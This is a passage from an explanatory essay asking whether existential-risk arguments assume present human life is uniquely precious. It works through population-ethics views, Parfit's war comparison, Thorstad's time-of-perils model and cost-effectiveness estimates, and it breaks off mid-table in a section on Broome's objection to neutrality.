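# Do existential risk arguments assume that present human life is uniquely precious?

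## What existential risk arguments claim, and what "uniquely precious" could mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Several philosophers argue that reducing such risks should be among the world's top priorities. To some listeners, this argument seems to assume that present human life is uniquely precious, meaning that human life as it now exists has a special value that nothing could replace.

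Whether existential risk arguments need the premise that present human life is uniquely precious is mostly a question in value theory, the part of philosophy concerned with what is good and what makes one outcome better than another. The question is hard to answer because "uniquely precious" can mean at least four things. This section first describes what writers on existential risk say they want to prevent, then separates those meanings.

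### What counts as an existential risk

Nick Bostrom gave the founding definition in his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*. He called a risk existential if its bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit that life's potential. About a decade later he reworded the definition, so that an existential risk is one that threatens Earth's intelligent life with premature extinction, or with the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Thorstad (2023) uses this later version in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, even while arguing that defenders of risk reduction overstate its value.

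*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) explains why the word "premature" is included. Humanity will go extinct eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and an extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe anyone could act on.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most obvious way for that to happen, but civilisation might also collapse everywhere and never recover, or the world might slide into a permanent dystopia. Greaves adds extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. In all these cases except extinction, people go on living, perhaps for a very long time, but lose the better future they might have had.

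In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari points out that humanity's possible futures include genocides, wars and many years of mass suffering. If "potential" covers every possible future, then extinction is bad partly because it prevents the horrible ones, which is odd. One of Maheshwari's solutions is to count only the good futures, as Bostrom already does with the word "desirable".

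Neither definition refers to the worth of the people alive now, and only Ord's mentions humanity, a word he uses broadly. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post by Convergence Analysis, a research group on these risks, quotes Ord as saying that he singles out humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people one day give rise to. Bostrom goes further and sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what people have reason to value. He thinks that if humans changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people of today, this need not be a catastrophe in any sense.

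These definitions pick out a class of events without establishing that the events would be bad, although the word "catastrophe" suggests it. Anyone who wants to show that they would be terrible still has to argue for it. Greaves says that philosophers disagree about whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. The Convergence Analysis post accepts, as an oddity of Ord's wording, that an existential catastrophe might in theory turn out not to be bad, for instance if other moral agents would have made good use of humanity's share of the universe.

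Some critics have the opposite worry, that the definition makes present people count for too little. Bostrom placed world wars and the Black Death in a lower category, disasters from which humanity can recover, and classed the genocide of a people as a "local" risk. He wrote that for the species as a whole, even the worst of these disasters are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, treats this as callous. It also objects, more sharply, that people who commit genocide seek to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good, which looks like a permanent loss of human potential by Bostrom's own standard. Bostrom had said that a risk can be "endurable" in his sense and still be unacceptable and very serious. That is a fair defence of the label, but it doesn't justify calling these disasters "mere ripples".

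### Parfit's three outcomes

Much of the case for treating extinction as a separate category goes back to a thought experiment in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit described three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He then asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

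Most people choose the first gap, which is larger when measured in deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds 80 million, so the first gap is 99 times the second. Parfit thought the second gap was much larger, because the 80 million survivors are the possible ancestors of everyone who would ever live afterwards. If the survivors die too, all those later lives are lost, along with whatever value they would have held. Estimates of the number of those lives run into the trillions and far beyond.

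The comparison assumes that the survivors recover. In Maheshwari's retelling, the 99% war leads to a dark age that could last for centuries, but not forever. If the survivors' descendants never recovered, the 99% war would be an existential catastrophe under both definitions, and most of the loss would fall in the first gap.

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Émile P. Torres draws a distinction that captures what divides Parfit from the majority. *Going extinct* is the process by which humanity ends, and *being extinct* is the state afterwards, much as dying differs from being dead. Two people might agree that a pandemic that killed everyone would be terrible, though one considers only the suffering and the 8 billion shortened lives, while the other also considers the people who would now never exist. Both would judge the pandemic worse as the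 deaths mounted, but only the second would judge it suddenly much worse at the last death.

In other work, Torres sorts the possible positions into three families, and one case shows how they differ. Suppose everyone on Earth freely decides not to have children. No one dies early or suffers as a result, and the last human dies of old age after about 120 years.

On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and deaths involved in going extinct. If it involves no suffering and no early deaths, nothing bad has happened. Jan Narveson, who held that people have no duty to keep the species going, is an example, and Torres also holds a version of this view.

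On a *further-loss view*, being extinct is a loss beyond the deaths and suffering involved in going extinct. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Parfit also held a further-loss view.

A *pro-extinctionist* thinks that being extinct would be better than carrying on. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, would welcome the childless world but not Parfit's wars, because he accepts extinction only when people bring it about by not having children. Most pro-extinctionists also rule out killing anyone.

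Most people use "human extinction" to mean the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, but many futurists count any successors as human too. Torres argues that someone who hopes digital beings will replace our species is a pro-extinctionist in the narrower sense, though that person can sincerely claim to oppose human extinction in the broader one.

### Some vocabulary for value

A thing has *instrumental value* if it is valuable because of what it leads to, as money is. It has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake, as most people think a friend's happiness is. Many philosophers call final value "intrinsic value". In a Prindle Institute (2025) interview, the philosopher Jeff Sebo contrasts possessions, which matter for the benefits they bring us, with beings such as his dog, who matter for their own sakes. Many things have both kinds of value, such as a good doctor, who is useful to her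 patients and would still matter if she never treated another one.

An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than which. One simple axiology ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, so a world where everyone has just enough to eat is better than one where one person starves and the rest have plenty. An axiology does not by itself determine what anyone should do, because someone can think an outcome better and still deny that anyone has a duty to produce it.

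The most common axiology in this debate is the *total view*, on which an outcome is better the greater its total welfare, no matter who has it. If two worlds are equally happy on average and one has twice as many happy people, the larger one is better. Thorstad criticizes existential risk arguments but assumes a broadly totalist axiology, because many people think that is the most charitable one to grant the other side.

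Adding up welfare requires a *zero level* of lifetime welfare, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. A life whose joys exactly made up for its pains would be at this level. Adding a life above the zero level raises total welfare, and adding one below it lowers the total.

On a *person-affecting view*, adding happy people does not make an outcome better. An outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. So if a couple decide not to have a child who would have had a happy life, they have made nothing worse, because their decision is worse for nobody.

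To express Parfit's comparison in arithmetic, let P be the future welfare of people alive today and F the welfare of everyone born later. Assume that the survivors of the war that kills 99% of people have average lives and that their descendants recover fully, so that F stays about the same.

| | Total view | Simple person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | P + F | P |
| War that kills 99% | 0.01P + F | 0.01P |
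| War that kills everyone | 0 | 0 |
| First gap (peace to 99%) | 0.99P | 0.99P |
| Second gap (99% to 100%) | 0.01P + F | 0.01P |

On the total view, the second gap is larger whenever F is more than 0.98P, meaning the whole future of humanity holds at least about as much welfare as today's people have left. For the second gap to be *much* larger, as Parfit said, F has to be many times P. The right-hand column leaves out F because whether those later people exist depends on the outcome. The first gap is then 99 times the second, which agrees with the majority's answer.

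In the childless world, everyone alive keeps P and only F is lost. Narveson gives F no weight, Sidgwick counts its loss as immense, and anyone who thinks F is negative will count its loss as a gain. These sums leave out the pain of dying and everything other than welfare, though a person might mourn the end of science or music apart from its effect on anyone's happiness. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of non-welfare value could also count as an existential catastrophe, and she notes that it is less clear what person-affecting views in general imply about extinction than what Narveson's simple version implies.

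### Four claims in one phrase

The phrase "present human life is uniquely precious" runs together four claims:

- *Positive*: human life is good on balance.
- *Human*: humans themselves are what has value, over and above the happiness, knowledge or anything else to be found in their lives.
- *Irreplaceable*: nothing else could make good their loss.
- *Present*: lives being lived now count for more than later ones, or count instead of them.

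The last meaning has a mild version and a strong one. Someone who gives people living next century half as much weight as people alive today holds the mild version, and someone who gives them no weight holds the strong one.

None of these implies the others. A minor portrait that is the only likeness ever painted of its sitter is irreplaceable, but it may be far from the best picture in the museum. Similarly, someone could think that nothing would make up for the loss of humanity without thinking that humanity is better than every other form of life, or even that human life is good on balance.

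Something can also be vital without being valuable in itself. A country's survival after a crop failure may depend on the frozen seeds in a seed bank, yet nobody would miss the seeds if farmers could get their crops back another way. Humans could be vital to the future in the same way. Ord names humanity in his definition partly for this reason, since he describes people as the beings who can push the world towards what is best. But he also says that part of the value of what we do lies in what we do to and for humans, so he doesn't value humans only for what they can bring about.

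Someone can accept either the positive claim or the human claim without the other. A patient whose remaining months hold nothing but pain still has worth as a person, although her life is no longer good for her. And someone can think human lives are very good but locate all the value in welfare, so that people matter only because they experience it. As for the present claim, an ambulance crew can give the man on the pavement priority over next year's casualties without believing that his life is better than theirs, or that it has a kind of value no other creature's life could have.

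Some philosophers hold some of these claims without the others. Greaves, for example, writes that humans are special among the species now on Earth because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being and the intelligence that has let them develop technology and raise their standard of living, and may one day let them settle other worlds. But a page later she says that if some other kind of being with the same two properties replaced *Homo sapiens*, it need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

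The reasons people give for reducing existential risk are just as mixed. According to *Ethics of existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord alone discusses five moral foundations for it, including the deaths and suffering of people alive at the time, the loss of the future, and considerations about the past. Maheshwari's review mentions Ord's appeals to humanity's "civilisational virtues" and to its cosmic significance. These reasons are unlikely to share a single premise, so the more useful question is which of the four claims each argument needs.

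## The argument from future lives

The best-known argument for reducing existential risk, which underlies Parfit's comparison of the two wars, is that extinction would prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later. Nick Bostrom turned it into a calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and again in a longer 2013 paper. Greaves and MacAskill then based strong longtermism on it in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). This view holds, roughly, that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are the ones that do the most good in the far future.

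### The premises

The argument starts from an estimate of how many people will live in the future. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, or 10 million centuries. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper assumes 10 billion lives per century and only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts that long. If it did, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives, and 0.1% of that is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. This is the *expected* number of future lives, an average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It comes to 12,500 future people for each person now alive.

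If people settle other planets, or if computers can host conscious minds, the number of future lives is far larger. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates about 10³⁰ lives, and most of the people in his larger futures are digital.

The argument also assumes that future lives would be good on balance. If they were bad on balance, the same arithmetic would favour early extinction, so the argument depends heavily on evidence about how good lives are.

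The argument also relies on the total view's assumption that value adds up, applied to lives at every date. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state explicitly that when something happens has no bearing on how much it matters morally. This amounts to denying that present lives are especially precious because of when they occur. If each century instead counted for half as much as the one before, all later centuries together, even if they went on forever, would count for only as much as this one, because a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on comes to one.

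The claim about adding lives is more controversial, since people who hold person-affecting views reject it. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, notes that Greaves and MacAskill offer these people an alternative, which is to improve the well-being of a future population that will be large in any case. This is a good reason to prevent a permanent dystopia, but not obviously a reason to prevent extinction.

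Finally, the argument assumes that people today can change the odds. Parfit didn't need this premise because he only compared outcomes, but anyone deciding where to send money does. Thorstad reports Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved. Such estimates rely on expected value, which treats a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people as equal to saving a thousand people for certain. Some philosophers call it fanatical to let tiny chances of vast gains determine what to do, and they can accept every other premise and still reject the conclusion.

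### Bostrom's sum

Bostrom's 2003 essay argued that if space could support vast numbers of happy people, each year of delay in settling it means many potential lives are never lived. Even so, he argued that a total utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed, because reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The 2013 paper includes a more modest case. Suppose humanity never leaves Earth, and a billion people live here at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some measure cuts existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. Its expected value in lives is:

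10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

So cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, and cutting it by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point is worth 10 billion, more than the number of people now alive.

The 8 billion people living today make up less than a millionth of this sum. Each of them counts as much as each person who comes later. As a group, though, they matter mostly because the later people can't exist without them. Their instrumental value is over a million times their final value.

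So the argument needs the positive claim but not the human claim. The total view counts welfare no matter who has it, and instead of humans Newberry counts "human-life-equivalents", a unit meant to cover whatever people may turn into.

The argument also does not depend on humanity being irreplaceable. On the total view, another species would fully make up for the loss if it produced as much welfare as humanity would have. The argument requires only that no one else would in fact do so, and any chance that someone would reduces the expected loss from extinction. This is nearly the opposite of claiming that present human life is uniquely precious.

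### People as containers

Many critics object that the argument undervalues people, because the total view treats them as containers of value. The philosopher Tom Regan compared people, seen this way, to cups that have no value of their own and matter only for the drink inside, sweet or bitter.

If everyone on Earth died painlessly tonight and 8 billion strangers with equally good lives ahead of them appeared tomorrow, total welfare would stay the same, so on the total view the world would be no worse. Most people would say that 8 billion people had lost their lives and that the strangers' happiness did nothing to make up for it. The same worry applies to the 80 million survivors in Parfit's story, whose own lives add very little to the total compared with those of their descendants.

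Total utilitarians reply that this reverses their reasons. They say that welfare matters because it is good for someone, and that they add it up because they care about each person who has it. Richard Yetter Chappell has developed this reply by arguing that a utilitarian can value each person's welfare as a separate end. Someone who swaps a twenty-pound note for two tens loses nothing, but when a lifeguard who can reach either one swimmer or two rightly saves the two, the death of the third is still a loss that the rescue doesn't cancel. A utilitarian can value people in this way and still choose the larger number.

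This reply answers the charge about the utilitarian's attitude but changes none of the verdicts, so the world of strangers still counts as exactly as good as ours. The reply is also more convincing for people who exist than for people who might. A drowned swimmer has lost something, but if humanity dies out, there is nobody who has lost those 10¹⁶ future lives. The utilitarian can say that a good life is good for whoever gets it, even if its absence is bad for no one. To the critic, this still treats a possible person as a container waiting to be filled. Anyone who finds this objection forceful has a reason to look for a different argument, one that gives people a value that doesn't pass to their replacements.

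### Whether this century has to be special

The argument may require the present time to be special, though not present lives. Saving humanity from this century's dangers is worth little if the next century's dangers destroy it. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) makes this point precise with a model. An earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), credits the model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

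Let v be the value of a century of human existence, and let r be the chance of extinction in each century, the same every time. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Counting v for each century that humanity survives, the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century this comes to 4v, and at 0.1% it comes to 999v.

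Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, and those add up to v/r. The gain is therefore:

fr × v/r = fv

The gain from removing all of this century's risk is v, whatever the level of risk. At 20% per century, the value of the future rises from 4v to 5v. At 2%, it rises from 49v to 50v. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the expected future after this century is shorter by the same proportion.

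This greatly reduces Bostrom's estimate. His conservative case assumes a billion lives per century. If the risk stays at 20% per century and humanity survives this one, the expected total is 5 billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ then saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with Bostrom's 100 million.

Bostrom's figure requires cutting the *cumulative* risk, the chance that humanity goes extinct at any point in the billion years. Thorstad objects that such a cut is not as small as it looks. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long at a constant risk, the risk must be below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%.

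The same correction can change how money should be spent. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. In the most favourable of their three models, this costs between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. When he also assumed that the spending lowers risk only in this century, it rose to between $250 and $1,000. His benchmark for global health charities is about $100.

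A defender might reply that later centuries will be worth more than this one. If value grows in proportion to time, a 10% cut in this century's risk at r = 20% gains 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5v. Growth adds much more when risk is low. At a risk of 0.2%, the same 10% cut gains almost 50,000v if value grows with the square of time. This reply therefore gives the least support to people who think the world is very dangerous, although they often want to spend the most on safety.

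Lowering the risk in every future century doesn't make the argument work either. Even permanently cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth, to 18%, would gain only five-ninths of v.

A fall in risk after the present danger has passed rescues the argument. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose that risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v, so an 80% chance of surviving it is worth 800v. Removing this century's risk gains 200v, compared with v if risk stayed at 20% in later centuries.

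The fall in risk has to come soon. The following table gives Thorstad's figures for a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming that risk stays at 20% per century until the perils end.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, and a long, happy life probably follows, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

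### Will the risk fall?

Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but he expects the danger to pass if humanity survives long enough to grow wiser. According to Thorstad, Ord compares humanity to a young person who has become powerful before becoming wise. He hopes humanity will acquire civilisational virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, and then act to reduce the risk. A civilisation can have virtues that its average member lacks, so Ord's hope doesn't depend on individual people becoming much better.

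Thorstad mainly objects that Ord says little about why these virtues should grow, or how they would lower risk so far and so fast. On unity, for example, he argues that a country with 5% of the world's people that looks after only its own citizens ignores 95% of what is at stake. If it joined a united world, it would take into account at most 20 times as much. Thorstad thinks the argument needs a change orders of magnitude larger. He also points out that risk is supposed to be high now because technology has become so powerful, and that later technology will be even more powerful.

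Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for the same conclusion on economic grounds. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. A sensible society would therefore move workers and research from producing goods to improving safety. In his model, risk rises at first, then falls towards zero.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he has two doubts. First, danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction fear engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, which come from technological progress. Safety research can even create new dangers, since a technology that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Second, the result depends on societies spending the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

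Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century, so removing it would barely change a total risk of one in six. A deliberately released disease could travel to Mars with the colonists. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they are many millennia away, and the table shows that a fall in risk is worth little if it comes that late. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that an artificial intelligence might end the perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single manager.

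These doubts leave open whether risk will fall. A constant 20% per century is a bold forecast too, since it gives humanity about a one-in-70,000 chance of lasting another 5,000 years. A person who is unsure should average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that risk will stay at 20% and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1% after this century. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 21v to her. Moving one percentage point of her confidence to a fall to one in a million would add about 2,000v.

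So the argument can hold despite considerable doubt about the time of perils, but it then depends more on unlikely futures of enormous value, and the charge of fanaticism was about that dependence.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The large numbers also assume that the population stays large as long as humanity survives, which recent demography gives reasons to doubt. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world's fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. In that case only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, and the 8 billion alive today make up between a fifth and a third of the total rather than a tiny share. High-fertility groups might reverse the decline, though many demographers think this unlikely, and nobody can be confident about birth rates a thousand years from now.

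Parfit's verdict depends on the survivors recovering. If the population instead stayed at 1% of what it would have been, the gap between peace and a war that kills 99% of people would be 99 times the gap between that war and extinction on the total view as well.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, investigate this with economic models of how many children people have. They grant that value adds up and that most lives lie in the future. They also assume that governments care only about people alive now, and that governments divide their safety budget so that an extra dollar does equal good for those people wherever it goes. For a donor who cares about all generations, the best risk to reduce is then the one with the highest *long-term value ratio*:

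percentage of lives lost in the long run ÷ percentage of lives lost now

Extinction eliminates 100% of both present and future lives, so the ratio of the share of future lives lost to the share of present lives lost is 1. If a disaster kills 10% of people and the population later recovers, the ratio is below 1, and preventing extinction has the advantage. If the population stays 10% smaller forever, the ratio is 1, and neither has the advantage.

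Whether the population recovers depends on what determines family size. In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and can support more children, so the population recovers. But if social norms determine family size, the survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and a disaster that kills half the population leaves it half as large as it would otherwise have been from then on.

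In Gary Becker and Robert Barro's standard economic model of modern fertility, wages rise when workers are scarce. Higher wages make children easier to afford, but they also increase the income lost by taking time away from work. With the numbers Alexandrie and Eden chose, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13% and shrinks further after larger ones. They warn against relying on these figures.

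Their more robust result concerns disasters that destroy people and property together. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the world's people and destroys half its factories, houses and machines. Each survivor has as much to work with as before, so wages and decisions about having children don't change. The population stays at half what it would otherwise have been, and the ratio is 1. Alexandrie adds in a later summary that if the disaster also destroys natural resources in the same proportion, none of the three models predicts a recovery.

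The same reasoning can make saving a life today extraordinarily valuable, mainly because of the person's descendants. Alexandrie and Eden imagine a donor who pays $5,000 to save someone with anti-malaria bed nets and gives $40,000 of capital to the same region, so that the extra person doesn't reduce the capital available per person. At $45,000 per life, $100 saves about 0.0022 lives. If the population stays proportionally larger forever, and the future holds the 10²⁴ lives that Greaves and MacAskill expect, that $100 adds about 275 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on preventing pandemics adds 200 million.

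Alexandrie and Eden offer the sum as an illustration and say that nobody should take it literally. Their framework treats each size of disaster as a separate thing to spend money on, but a better vaccine programme lowers the chance of mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics. This overlap makes it harder to tell whether preventing extinction or something else is the best use of money. The framework also assumes that governments already spend sensibly on behalf of people alive now. If they neglect disasters that have never happened before, cheap ways of preventing extinction may remain unfunded.

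Such models may not hold indefinitely. Alexandrie and Eden accept that Malthusian conditions might return, either because evolution favours people who want large families or because machine labour grows until it runs out of energy or land. Populations would then recover after disasters, and extinction would regain much of its special status. The bed-net calculation requires the Becker and Barro model to hold indefinitely, even if it becomes possible to clone people or copy minds. If most future lives would be digital, as Newberry expects, the choices of human parents may be a poor guide to how many there will be.

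## The argument from people alive now

A much shorter argument for reducing existential risk leaves out everyone who has yet to be born. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If a programme lowers the chance that they all die in some catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the number of lives it saves in expectation is:

0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

This sum counts a death in an extinction the same as a death in a road accident. The total is large because extinction would kill so many people.

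The same arithmetic can make a risk that sounds small look unacceptable. Around 2000, physicists discussed whether a particle collider might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would start a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), one participant recalls pointing out that a guarantee of at most a 2 in 100,000 chance still allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive, an elementary point that many colleagues resisted.

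Someone can accept such sums without thinking that only present people count. A person who cares about every future generation can agree that 8.2 million lives are enough to justify a programme. Only someone who says that later people give us no reason to prevent extinction is making the strong version of the present claim. The sums do assume a modest version of the positive claim, that most people alive today would lose something by dying early.

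### What it costs to save them

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, examined whether this argument could justify real spending. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone had died then, they would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total.

Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years, and assumed that spending $1 billion a year would cut that risk to 0.99%. Each billion then saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation. He estimated a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200. Dividing a billion dollars by 330,000 gives only about $3,000. The mean is probably higher because he entered ranges instead of single figures, and the high end pulls the average up.

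Lewis estimates that preventing extinction costs $9,200 per year of life saved. That is far more than the best global health charities need, but he thinks it compares well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries. The cost would fall to a tenth if the risk were ten times higher or ten times easier to reduce. One reader of the post imagined a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and $1 billion of safety research that lowers this to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to $125 per life saved, compared with at least $3,000 for a charity that distributes bed nets. Because their estimates differ, Lewis and this reader could disagree about where to give even if they agreed completely about ethics.

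Lewis also shows that the implications of a person-affecting view depend on which people it counts. If it counts only people alive now, preventing an extinction in ten years' time is worth less than preventing one today, because some of those people will have died by then and anyone born in the meantime doesn't count. If it counts everyone who will be alive at the time, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is as bad as it seems. But almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a few generations almost everyone's existence depends on which policies were chosen. A view that covers the bomb's victims therefore has to count them regardless of which particular people they turn out to be.

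Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the argument to governments in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use roughly this figure to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

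Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States up to $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 330 million Americans, the package would save 330,000 of them in expectation, at about $1.2 million each. It therefore passes the ordinary cost-benefit test easily, even though the calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations. The weak point is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points, because nobody can check it against past catastrophes.

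They also prefer this argument for a political reason. If the size of the future justifies preventing extinction, it seems to justify almost any sacrifice by people today, which voters would not accept. Cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending than governments currently undertake, but it also sets a limit on it.

### Why possible people might not count

In the childless world, where nobody dies early, the sum for present lives comes to zero. Some philosophers think this is the right answer.

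Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". He reasoned that a benefit has to benefit somebody, so the people in the childless world have wronged nobody by having no children.

Narveson's view fits a pair of common judgements known as the *procreation asymmetry*. Almost everyone thinks a couple have a strong reason not to conceive if they know that any child of theirs would live in agony and die young. Few people think that knowing the child would be happy gives the couple any reason to conceive. A popular explanation is that the suffering child would exist and have a complaint, whereas a happy child who is never born has none.

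The asymmetry seems sensible for a single family, but any long human future will contain some terrible lives. If those lives count against that future and the good ones count for nothing, then universal childlessness would be an improvement, and so would painless extinction. A reader of Lewis's post argues that someone who holds the asymmetry and adds up welfare across all of time comes close to thinking that only preventing suffering matters. The usual reply is that happy lives can offset miserable ones but don't otherwise count in favour of a future. This may be right, but it gives happy lives some weight, which seems inconsistent with Narveson's slogan.

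Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a more systematic version of the view in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She starts from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle have to come from individuals, on their own behalf. She considers four reasons why causing or allowing extinction might be wrong:

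- It would prevent many happy people from existing.
- It would destroy the only known intelligent life, along with its civilisation and intellectual progress.
- Existing people would suffer pain or die early.
- Existing people would suffer psychologically, for instance from despair at having no future.

She accepts only the last two. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject anything. The loss of civilisation is not a loss to any particular person, so it matters under contractualism only when it makes someone's life worse.

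In the childless world, nobody suffers an early death, so any complaint has to be about psychological harm. The last generation would grow old with no younger people to nurse them or keep the power stations running, and many might grieve. If they all foresaw this and chose it, their complaint looks weak. But someone who decides against having a child hasn't agreed to live in a world without any children, so people can all choose freely and still end up with an outcome that many of them would have rejected.

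Scanlon meant contractualism as an account of what people owe one another, which he thought was only part of morality. So even if Finneron-Burns's argument shows that an extinction wrongs nobody, the extinction could still be bad.

James Lenman argues in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter when humanity ends. It may be good that there are rhinoceroses, but it doesn't follow that the world is better the more of them there are, or the longer they last. He thinks the same is true of humans. Since humanity will end at some point, some generation has to be the last, and postponing the end only changes which people experience it.

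According to Lenman, our reasons for wanting humanity to last are *generation-centred*. We care about our children and about projects that we share with people a little younger than ourselves, so we have reason to hope that extinction doesn't come soon. People in the year 50,000 will have the same reason to hope that it doesn't come soon after them. In his view, if everyone freely stopped having children, they would be giving up something of their own, but the universe would be no worse.

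A totalist will reject the comparison with rhinoceroses. Lenman points out that people rarely think as totalists do about anything else they value, but this doesn't refute the total view. His argument about the last generation also covers only the burden of being last. If humanity could end either in a nuclear war this year or by gradual decline in the distant future, the timing obviously matters to the people the war would kill.

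### Broome's objection to neutrality

Narveson was neutral about creating happy people. John Broome calls this view the *intuition of neutrality*, and in *Weighing Lives* (2004) he argues that nobody can fit it into a sensible ranking of outcomes.

Neutrality can't mean that a world with an extra person is exactly as good as the same world without him. Suppose Ben could exist with a welfare of 5 or 8. If both worlds were exactly as good as the world without Ben, they would be equally good. But the second is better, since Ben is better off and no one is worse off.

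So the two worlds must be hard to compare, just as a career in music may be neither better nor worse than a career in medicine, even if one of them came with slightly higher pay. Broome thinks neutrality then becomes "greedy", because it cancels out good and bad things unrelated to the extra person. In an example that applies this objection to extinction, Ann is already alive, and Ben will exist only if humanity survives.

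| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8 | never exists |
| Survival | 10 | 5 |
| Survival with more for Ben | 8 | 8 |

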